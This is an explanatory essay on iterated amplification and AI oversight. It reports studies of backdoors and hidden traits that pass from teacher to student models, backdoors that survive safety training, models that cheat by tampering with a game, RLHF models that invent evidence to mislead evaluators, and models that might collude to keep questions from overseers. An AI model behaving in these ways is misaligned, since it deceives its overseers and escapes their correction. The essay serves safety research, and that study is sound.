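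Christiano left open whether the impoverished overseer could still solve hard problems. If she can, her simple questions form a small core from which enough copies of her could build arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. Assuming that amplification works at all, he thought it equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one that a model learns from humans. *Towards formalizing universality* addresses the wider question of whether large enough teams of humans can carry out any reasoning, however complicated, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. In it, Christiano called a question-answering system "ascription universal" if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether the ideal tree of humans consulting one another is ascription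 universal.

### A corrigible team that isn't corrigible as a whole

Even if every copy is safe from attack, the group they form may behave badly. Christiano saw two ways for this to happen.

The group may favour messages that are good at spreading. Suppose a copy deep in the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. Most such replies would go no further, but one that persuaded each reader to pass it on would travel up the tree. A very large group gives such replies many chances to arise without anyone designing them.

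The patterns most likely to last are those that people tend to restore when they receive a garbled version. Tempting ideas are like this, whereas flashing lights that brainwashed viewers into passing them on might stop working after a small copying error. One defender of amplification argued that human research could get trapped by bad ideas in the same way, so the risk is no reason to prefer ordinary research. Another participant largely agreed, but pointed out that the tree consists of copies of one mind, connected through very narrow channels. An idea that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, and no colleague with a different temperament is there to object. Christiano thought that applying security and reliability amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably solve this problem, though he found it confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

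A group can also start pursuing a goal in a dangerous way through a series of harmless steps. One copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the description gives short journey times as the goal, the best plan by that standard might include contracts that the city can never cancel, because a later change of mind would lengthen journeys. That plan would take control away from the user, even though no copy intended to.

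Christiano suggests asking instead what the system should do given that the description is its best guess about the user's values. The guess may be wrong, so the system has a reason to check with the user. Copies should also notice and reject any step that amounts to making sure the user can't stop them. He said he didn't know exactly what an overseer would have to do to remain corrigible, or whether copies could keep this attitude throughout a long computation. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage it today, but he was counting mainly on theoretical progress in understanding what makes optimization incorrigible.

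When the input is split among copies, a copy that receives only a pointer labelled "values" can't tell that the values belong to someone who is available to answer questions, or that the description of them is a guess, unless an earlier copy included that information.

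## Do distilled models inherit their teachers' weaknesses?

Splitting an input among copies protects the amplified system, but each round ends with a single fast model, the student, that reads the whole question. The student can inherit the teacher's weaknesses by copying bad answers from its training data, by learning features similar to the teacher's so that the same inputs mislead both, or by picking up traits from data that show no sign of them. Filtering the data helps only with the bad answers.

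### Copying the bad answers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare string of letters. Researchers can use backdoors to study inheritance because they plant the weakness themselves and know exactly what it is.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families to refuse any request containing the string "tq". Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained "tq". The researchers trained a smaller student model from the same family on these answers and on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. They measured how often teacher and student refused requests containing "tq", requests containing one of six other two-letter strings, and ordinary requests.

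The students' backdoors differed from their teachers'. When the string came at the end of the request, the Qwen teachers refused 99% of the time, whatever the string. Their students refused 95% of the time for "tq" but only 44% for other strings, so the backdoor became narrower. When the string could appear anywhere, the Gemma backdoor became weaker and broader. Refusals fell from almost 100% in the teachers to 79% in the students for "tq", and rose from 14% to 26% for other strings. In the same test, the Qwen students refused only 16% of the time for "tq", no more often than for other strings.

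For comparison, Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. When the trigger came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor anyway and refused 87% to 93% of the time. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, refused only about 10% of the time without a teacher, 62% when it learned from the teacher's text, and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

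Bad answers in 5% of the training data were therefore enough to make two of the three students fail reliably, regardless of the teacher. In iterated amplification, an input pattern that spoils a few percent of the amplified system's answers could also make the next model fail reliably, if the pattern is easy to learn.

### Learning the same blind spots

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this happens because classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people, and networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns. A student can therefore share its teacher's weaknesses even if every answer it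 copied was correct.

Papernot and colleagues proposed distillation as a defence in 2015. They trained a network on the softened label probabilities of another network of the same design, and on one test network the success rate of a known attack fell from 95% to under 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner soon designed attacks that succeeded every time, with or without this "defensive distillation". The defence had mostly removed the signal that the older attack used to guide its search, but the weaknesses remained. Security amplification measures an agent by how hard it is to attack, so the same mistake is possible there if a poor search misses weaknesses that exist.

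Distillation can also pass on robustness. Goldblum and colleagues showed in 2019 that a student can inherit much of a robust teacher's resistance to altered images even if it trains only on unaltered ones. They also introduced adversarially robust distillation, which trains the student to respond to an altered image with the teacher's answer for the original. Small students trained this way resisted attacks better than networks of the same size trained against attacks without a teacher. But the experimenters limited in advance how much an attacker could change each image, and nobody can set such a limit on the ways a consultant's report might mislead a transit planner.

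Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2023, when prompts designed to defeat the safety training of open models often worked on commercial chatbots too. The prompts worked especially well on OpenAI's models, and one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers suggested that these facts were connected, but the chatbots also differed in many other ways. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Angell and colleagues, who found in 2025 that distillation on harmless data makes such prompts transfer more readily. An attacker who obtained the fast model from one round could therefore use it to look for attacks on the next round's model.

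### Traits that the data do not show

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can acquire a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
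4. A student that starts from the same base model as the teacher trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and over 60% of the time after training on number sequences from a teacher instructed to love owls. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Students trained only on its filtered numbers gave malicious answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for control students.

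The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A theorem in the paper helps to explain why. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that the teacher takes one small training step Δ_T that reduces some loss L, such as its distance from loving owls. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on any set of inputs x. If J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters, the teacher's outputs have moved by about J(x)Δ_T. With squared error as the measure of distance, the student's step is

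Δ_S = b · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] Δ_T,

where b is a positive step size and E is the average over the inputs. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ_S · Δ_T = b · E‖J(x)Δ_T‖²,

which can't be negative because it is an average of squares. The teacher's step pointed downhill on L, so the student's step can't point uphill. This is true whatever the inputs are, including lists of numbers.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0. The model's number predictions depend on u + v, and its liking for owls depends on u alone. Training on owls raises the teacher's u to 0.1, which also shifts its number predictions by 0.1. A student that learns only the numbers raises both weights equally, to 0.05 each. Its number predictions now match the teacher's, and it has half the teacher's liking for owls. If the model's number predictions didn't depend on u, the same data wouldn't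 change its liking for owls.

The theorem covers one small training step by each model, while real training takes thousands. It gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be negligible. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher instructed to love owls, since the instruction doesn't change its parameters.

Iterated amplification easily meets the shared-base condition, because each round's model normally continues from the previous one. The overseer may provide some protection if she writes the final answer in her own words, since the patterns in the copies' text may not survive, though they may if she pastes in what the copies wrote. The experiments on subliminal learning train students directly on the teacher's output, so they don't settle whether her rewriting helps.

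### How general is the effect?

Later studies confirmed the effect but found that its strength varies greatly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with three openly available models. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Preferences for politicians transmitted more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen named him in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred them. Inspecting the data would have done little to reveal a teacher's preference, since a simple classifier could barely tell the numbers of a teacher that preferred pandas from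 those of an ordinary one.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's rank limits how complex it can be. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 9% of answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it did so in 50% of answers at rank 32, but in only 1% at rank 1 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights. At rank 32, the rate also fell from 50% to 13% when they removed the standard system prompt, the opening instruction used throughout training. These results suggest that a developer could avoid the effect by training the whole model. But the strongest transfer occurred in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning procedure.

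*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that traits transfer because the student learns to shift its internal activity in a fixed direction, which is partly specific to the model. Traits that the researchers could not induce by adding such a direction themselves, including a liking for raccoons or frogs, did not transfer either. The need for a shared base model is also less strict than it first seemed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on a million sequences of numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of answers, up from none, and the Qwen student in 57% to 80%, with one run per setting. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary language.

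Training on a teacher's benign data can pass on harmful traits as well as favourite animals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered the internal activity of two teachers and trained students on benign data from them. They then measured how much of the change in the teacher's behaviour reached the student, using 100 prompts that test whether a model will assist with harmful requests. The share was as high as 0.61 for Qwen. For Llama 2 it was 0.25 to 0.32, and only once the alteration passed a threshold. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, made a teacher cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on numbers the teacher generated cheated in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the base model.

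Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%. A student from a different model family learned nothing from answers from the same kind of teacher.

Testing a student only for its teacher's own trait can miss part of what the student picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer between related traits, for example from a teacher that prefers Tokyo to a student that prefers Kyoto. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine.

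### Triggers that never appear in the training data

The most worrying weakness for iterated amplification would be a rare one that ordinary questions never reveal. Mansurov and colleagues tested whether such a weakness can survive distillation. Their teachers refused at least 99% of requests that contained a trigger, but none of the students' training data showed this backdoor. The students learned either from text their teacher wrote or from its full probabilities for each next token. The table gives the average refusal rate of four students on requests containing the trigger that transferred best.

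| Training material | Text only | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Answers to ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The untrained students refused 0.75% of the time, so the text passed on almost nothing. This trigger was made of common words that also appear separately in ordinary text, which may have helped it transfer through the probabilities.

Students that trained only on number sequences from a teacher that had studied a science benchmark improved by 3.2 percentage points on average. In the one student the researchers checked, training on an ordinary teacher's numbers produced more than half as large a gain. Mansurov and colleagues argue that a broad trait shifts the teacher's probabilities almost everywhere, whereas a conditional rule shifts them only when its trigger appears.

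A student can inherit a behavior that its training data doesn't show. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt mentioned a woman's name, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. After learning from the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names (15% to 39% across the three students), compared with 95.5% for the teachers. They never did so for prompts with men's names. Training on sampled numbers without the probabilities also passed on the behavior, but it took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

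In iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues described it, the model learns to predict final answers, which is closer to learning from text. This is safer with respect to rare triggers, but the total amount of training over many rounds could be very large.

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors in language models could persist through standard safety training, especially in the largest models they tested. Adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains against it, sometimes taught the models to recognize the triggers for their backdoors more precisely. The models then behaved well on the developers' test inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

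### Several generations

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) noted that research on subliminal learning had covered a single step of distillation, and suggested testing whether traits persist over several. The experiments on hidden triggers and adversarial inputs described above also cover one step from teacher to student.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the number-sequence experiment to ten generations. They taught three copies of Qwen to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set, had it write sequences to train the next copy, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first generation 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

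The researchers also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. By the tenth generation, this measure had fallen much less, to about 57% of the teacher's value at the layer they mainly used. Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal shift was still there on every prompt. Adding one student's shift to the untouched base model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that is still present.

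The study is small. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish.

Traits visible in the training text can also grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on its predecessor's writing. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one part of the study, they grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and growth usually made the writing less coherent. One trait, superstitious optimism, grew when the first model was given 24 examples of it but faded almost to nothing with 26.

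By contrast, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights and trained the model to prefer the newest model's answers over the original's. When each cycle started fresh, this preference training seldom amplified anything. In the 2018 experiments, X trained continuously without restarting, and Christiano and colleagues expected many later applications to train it against a learned reward. Both choices resemble the conditions under which traits grew, although a working amplification step would also correct some of these traits.

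A rough calculation, not taken from any source, gives a sense of how inherited weaknesses add up. If each round introduces new weaknesses of size w and passes on a share r of the old ones, the total approaches w / (1 − r). That is about 2.6w with König and colleagues' highest ratio, 0.61. It is about 10w with 0.90, the average share of owl mentions that survived each step after the first in Vo and colleagues' chains. Both figures assume that amplification does not change inherited weaknesses. If instead each answer depends on ten calls and one bad call spoils it, failures grow unless distillation passes on fewer than one in ten of them.

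### An adversary inside the loop

One response is to search for weaknesses during training, before the next round can inherit them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that iterated amplification might even let designers steer the training process away from inputs that could be adversarial. Hubinger worked out a detailed scheme in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*. It adds an adversary, a second model that learns to predict how good the main model's answers are:

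1. The overseer receives a question and either answers it or splits it into two subquestions.
2. The adversary predicts how well the main model would answer each subquestion.
3. The subquestion with the worse prediction goes back to step 1, with some randomness in the choice, and the main model answers the other.
4. The overseer combines the two answers, or asks two more subquestions.

The main model trains on the resulting answers, and the adversary trains on how far the main model fell short of them. Human effort therefore goes to the weakest parts of the tree, and once the adversary is confident enough in the model's answers, the model can take over some of the overseer's work. The adversary can also help find the source of a bad answer. If each question splits in two and the tree has a million questions at the bottom, a reviewer with a perfect adversary could follow the weakest branch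 down about 20 levels and skip the rest.

Hubinger described three ways the scheme could fail. First, one of the two models could become much stronger than the other, though he thought letting each call the other might help. Second, the models could develop goals of their own and cooperate to keep certain questions away from the human. Third, the main model might misbehave only on an input that no adversary can construct, such as one containing the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. He considered the last two problems unsolved and said the proposal was not a plan for building a safe general AI system.

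A reader summarizing the scheme for the Alignment Newsletter liked the idea but thought amplification, distillation and iteration didn't need separate procedures, since the model already trains during amplification. The reader also objected that the scheme always sends exactly one subquestion to the human, when the adversary's confidence could determine whether to send none, one or both. Hubinger agreed that amplification and iteration could probably be merged, but he kept distillation because it provides extra training without using more of the human's time.

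Neither change deals with rare triggers. The adversary learns from cases where the model's answer was bad, and a backdoor produces no such cases until its trigger appears in training. If the adversary starts from the same base model, it may also share the main model's blind spots and predict good answers in cases the main model gets wrong.

Christiano proposed a way to train a model against inputs that nobody can construct, which Hubinger formalized in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary only has to describe a kind of situation, such as "the input contains convincing proof that the overseers have lost control". An amplified version of the model then judges whether the original would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalizes the original if so. The descriptions must not include the bad behaviour itself, for instance by specifying an input that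 makes the model want to kill everyone, because no model could pass such a test. The judge is made of copies of the model under test, so any weakness that the copies share could affect its verdict.

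## What happens when overseers judge questions outside human experience?

Training produces every part of the loop except the human overseer. Voting and splitting try to make the system answer as she would at her best, so her judgment is the standard for everything else. It is least reliable on questions no human has had to answer before, and amplification produces more of these as it succeeds. A stronger system proposes options that nobody has considered, builds longer arguments than the overseer has ever judged, and turns hard problems into hypothetical cases that would never come up in ordinary life.

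People formed their moral judgments on a narrow range of cases, in which everyone has one body and one life and nobody can be copied. Christiano proposes splitting unfamiliar questions into familiar pieces, which works well for many questions of fact. An overseer can estimate the cost of an unprecedented tram line, for example, by adding up the costs of track, stations and drivers. But when the question is whether a new kind of being has rights, the difficulty is in combining the pieces, and the overseer still has to do that even if every piece is familiar.

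### Mistakes and changes of mind

An overseer makes an error when her answer is wrong by her own standards, applied with more time and care. Value drift is a change in those standards. A transit planner who undercounts night riders because she misread a table has made an error, and she will correct it if someone shows her the table again. A planner who has come to think, after ten rounds, that night riders matter less will see nothing to correct when she looks at the same table. As one researcher put it, people can't know what they will think until they have thought it, and if the new thoughts shift their goals, they no longer want to shift them back.

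Some changes in an overseer's standards are improvements, as when people give up a prejudice. A natural test is whether the overseer would approve of the change after considering all the arguments, but this test gives a single answer only if the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

In an invented example, an overseer gives some interest a weight x between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. Argument A moves her halfway to 1, and argument B moves her halfway to 0. If she hears A and then B, x goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she hears B first, it goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The gap remains if she keeps alternating between the arguments, with x approaching 1/3 if she always finishes with B and 2/3 if she always finishes with A. An overseer who added up the arguments would reach the same result in either order, but few people reason that way. When an overseer's conclusions depend on the path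 her reflection takes, an answer can be wrong by the standards she would have reached along one path and correct by those she would have reached along another.

### One question under two overseers

The next example is also invented, though Wei Dai has posed similar puzzles about creatures that evolve inside a computer game. He asks, for instance, whether a player may shut the game down if she saves it first, or if the same creatures are alive in another copy.

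Suppose a computer can run a digital copy of a person that thinks and remembers as the person does. Ana and Ben each oversee a separate run of iterated amplification. They agree on every familiar case. Both judge, for example, that killing a person is a grave wrong and that deleting a spare copy of a file is harmless.

In round one, Ana and Ben each judge whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical copies of a person. The model gives them the same two arguments in opposite orders. Ana first reads that the copy would be afraid and beg to live, and she concludes that each copy is a person. When she then reads that the other copy has all the same memories, she replies that killing someone is still murder if their twin survives. Ben reads about the memories first and concludes that what matters is whether the person's mind continues somewhere. When he then reads about the fear, he compares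 it to a patient's fear of an anaesthetic, which is real but mistaken. Ana's model learns to count every copy as a separate person, and Ben's learns to count all copies of a person as one.

In round two, a company that has run 1,000 copies of an engineer for a month asks whether it may delete 999 of them. Ana and Ben each ask their model how many people would die. Ana gets 999 and answers no, while Ben gets zero and answers yes.

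Ben has made an error by his own standards. He thought deletion was harmless because the remaining copy had the same memories, but after a month of separate work the copies have different ones. His model applied its rule to a case that his reasons don't cover, and a careful review of those reasons would catch the mistake. That review wouldn't settle whether Ana or Ben was right about identical copies. Neither had a view before hearing the arguments, so there is no earlier standard to go back to. By round three, their models will disagree about wages, votes and inheritance, which all depend on how many people there are.

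### Dai's case that humans are unsafe too

Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He once thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but he came to think that people probably judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations. The safety argument for iterated amplification starts from a trustworthy human and proceeds step by step to more powerful systems, and Dai objects to that starting point.

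Even a system that sincerely tries to help could damage people's values. It could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist. While working out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for inputs that make their values break down. Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation by other people's AI systems. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values, but a defender has no such measure because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

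One objector trusted instinct more than reflection, because a grand theory may call for killing a whole class of people, and the gut feeling that this is wrong is the safety check. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but that this fails when both err in the same direction or when one is confident enough to override the other. He counts Nazism and cults as possible examples. Another researcher pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved, and that people can often tell when they face a strange case. Dai granted that friendly discussion might eventually converge on the right answers, but he expected it to go wrong often in the short and medium term. An overseer's answers enter the training data in the short term, before such discussion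 has had time to converge.

Christiano accepts that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He distinguishes the overseer, who teaches the system how to reason corrigibly, from the user, whom the finished system serves. He agrees that iterated amplification must deal with the overseer's weaknesses, by training overseers and using them in ways that tolerate the weaknesses that remain. He treats the user's weaknesses as a separate problem, which developers can reduce by studying what corrupts values, building systems that are good at helping people clarify what they want, and choosing safer default settings.

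In the example, this would mean that Ana and Ben no longer have to decide whether deletion is killing. They would instead ask what the system should do for the company's owner, given its best guess about her values and how unsure that guess is. The answer might be to consult her. But the system would still have to choose which arguments to show her and in what order, so the order would affect the user's judgment instead of the overseer's.

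Dai's remaining disagreement is largely about priorities. He fears that calling these problems a matter of competence makes them look less urgent. An AI system could serve its users faithfully and still be far better at inventing weapons than at moral philosophy, which might leave everyone worse off. He also doubts that anyone can safely act as overseer. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he argues that the overseer's sense of how to be helpful faces the same dilemma as in the translation example, because she can't use it if she sees only fragments, and seeing everything could corrupt it.

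### How far a skilled argument moves people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions measured how well AI systems persuade people, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

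The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned after training with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
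|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, none of the individual estimates for 275 people was higher than the AI average. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

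The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted a conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often the partner had done so.

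Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation but less so about iterated amplification, because an overseer's answer goes into the training data soon after she hears the argument, and the next model still reflects that answer after she has returned to her old view.

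Unlike these participants, overseers would have training, more time and copies of the model to check claims for them. They would also talk to the system for months, and the study does not show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The study's topics were ordinary policy questions, on which people already had opinions.

Studies of moral advice come closer to the overseer's task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot with a persuasive goal shifted moral judgments by 0.087 on an index of proportional change, compared with −0.020 for a neutral chatbot. Two weeks later the figures were 0.158 and 0.030. The study had only about 50 participants, so the apparent growth may be noise, but the effect did not fade as the effect of the policy arguments did.

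People don't need to trust an AI adviser to follow its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models changed their judgments of everyday dilemmas just as much. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Requiring the model to explain itself may therefore protect an overseer less than hoped. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), with 6,896 participants in 12 countries, also found that people trusted AI advisers less but still shifted towards their advice.

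*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though it had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were more easily influenced, regardless of how much they trusted AI. If that holds for overseers, the conscientious people a developer would want to hire may be easier to sway. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that contradictory advice also sways people, so one system could push two overseers in different directions without aiming to.

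### Models that learn to convince

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can have a similar effect without any such instruction. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Many applications of iterated amplification would probably do the same.

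A small language model was trained with RLHF on two tasks. In one, it chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. RLHF raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward model built for the task. With a reward model built from general chatbot ratings, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points.

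The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, hid subtle fallacies in consistent arguments, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. A detector that had almost perfectly identified a model with a deliberately planted backdoor did no better than chance on the trained models.

The time limits made the evaluators' job hard, and the reward for programs was deliberately crude, since a program only had to pass the two simplest tests. Amplification is meant to provide the help these evaluators lacked, such as a copy of the model that checks every quotation against the passage. But the copies would have learned from the same approval signal and might accept the same fallacies. Checking quotations also wouldn't help with moral questions, which have no passage to check against.

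### What the safeguards cost

The easiest protection is to restrict what overseers see. The persuasion results suggest limiting the length and speed of the model's messages, since those limits removed its whole advantage over coached debaters. But the restricted AI systems still moved people by about 10 points. They also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, so overseers would lose accurate claims too. Filtering out dangerous arguments is harder because someone has to recognize them, and it could also block unexpected arguments that help people improve their values.

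A developer could instead have the system settle factual questions and leave moral ones open until people understand them better. Dai points out that there is often no safe default. Shutting down simulated creatures may be terrible if they matter morally, but running them forever wastes resources that could do good elsewhere if they don't. A cautious system may fail to act, or choose poor options because they look safe. Value questions are also hard to spot when the figures look purely factual.

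Using several independent overseers would at least expose the disagreement between Ana and Ben. The developer could also present the arguments in random order, so that order effects tend to cancel. Full independence requires a separate chain of models for each overseer, so three overseers would roughly triple the cost of the whole process. Overseers who hear the same one-sided case will probably be swayed in the same direction, since AI's advantage in the policy experiments held on all ten topics and in 45 of 49 subgroups. When overseers disagree, someone must decide how to resolve it. Averaging Ana's 999 deaths and Ben's zero gives about 500, which neither would accept.

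The last safeguard is to return to unassisted human judgment at intervals. A panel that never talks to the model could answer a fixed set of questions every few rounds, and a growing gap between its answers and the overseer's would be a warning. Overseers could also take breaks, though the evidence suggests two weeks may be too short and several months might be needed. But the panel can judge only questions that people understand without help, which are the ones where drift is least likely. A gap may also mean that the overseer has learned something the panel doesn't know.

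Dai has suggested a more ambitious form of this safeguard. The AI system would serve the conclusions of idealized humans, such as simulated people who live in a safe, familiar environment and face strange questions only when they feel ready. He thought simulating them was impractical for now, so the system would learn from real people in the meantime and treat what it learned as a hint. But it would have to resist real people who tried to change its final goal, which conflicts with corrigibility. Another researcher objected that sheltered people miss lessons that only experience teaches, as when the writer Christopher Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding after undergoing it. Christiano answered that idealized people could choose to have such experiences, and he thought iterated amplification could produce a system that was corrigible to them.

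Real panels would have trouble staying unassisted. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and those conversations can shift political views. A panel recruited after ten rounds would therefore bring opinions that earlier AI systems had helped to form, and it would be increasingly hard to work out what its members would have thought without those systems.

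## Does a nearly aligned system correct its own drift?

A panel of unassisted people can at best detect that a system has drifted, but Christiano hopes the system itself will correct much of the drift. He argues in *Corrigibility* that a system with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants will help her make the next version more accurate, so that small errors shrink over successive rounds.

### Why a flawed system might help to fix itself

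The argument concerns a type of agent that Christiano calls act-based. Such an agent judges each action by the overseer's short-term preferences, which include her preferences about how the agent itself behaves. The reasoning has six steps:

1. The overseer wants the agent to be corrigible. For example, she wants it to stop when she presses the off button, and she doesn't want it to lie to her.
2. An act-based agent therefore needs no special machinery to be corrigible. If she is unhappy with how corrigible it is, it has misjudged her preferences.
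3. It can get these preferences right without an accurate model of her.
4. Agents in general prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. An agent with a distorted version of her values would pass the distortion on, and later agents might add to it.
5. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only approximately, it knows that she would like the approximation to improve.
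6. Many different starting points therefore lead to the same place, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction".

Christiano's example for step 3, in *Act based agents*, is that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that users don't want their AI to kill them. He also expects that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the deception, and he expects agents to get better at such judgments as they become more capable.

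Step 5 fails for an agent that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and finds cooperation useful. If its values differ slightly from hers, the two become adversaries. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking on a balance beam, where any wrong step is a fall, and his own picture to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

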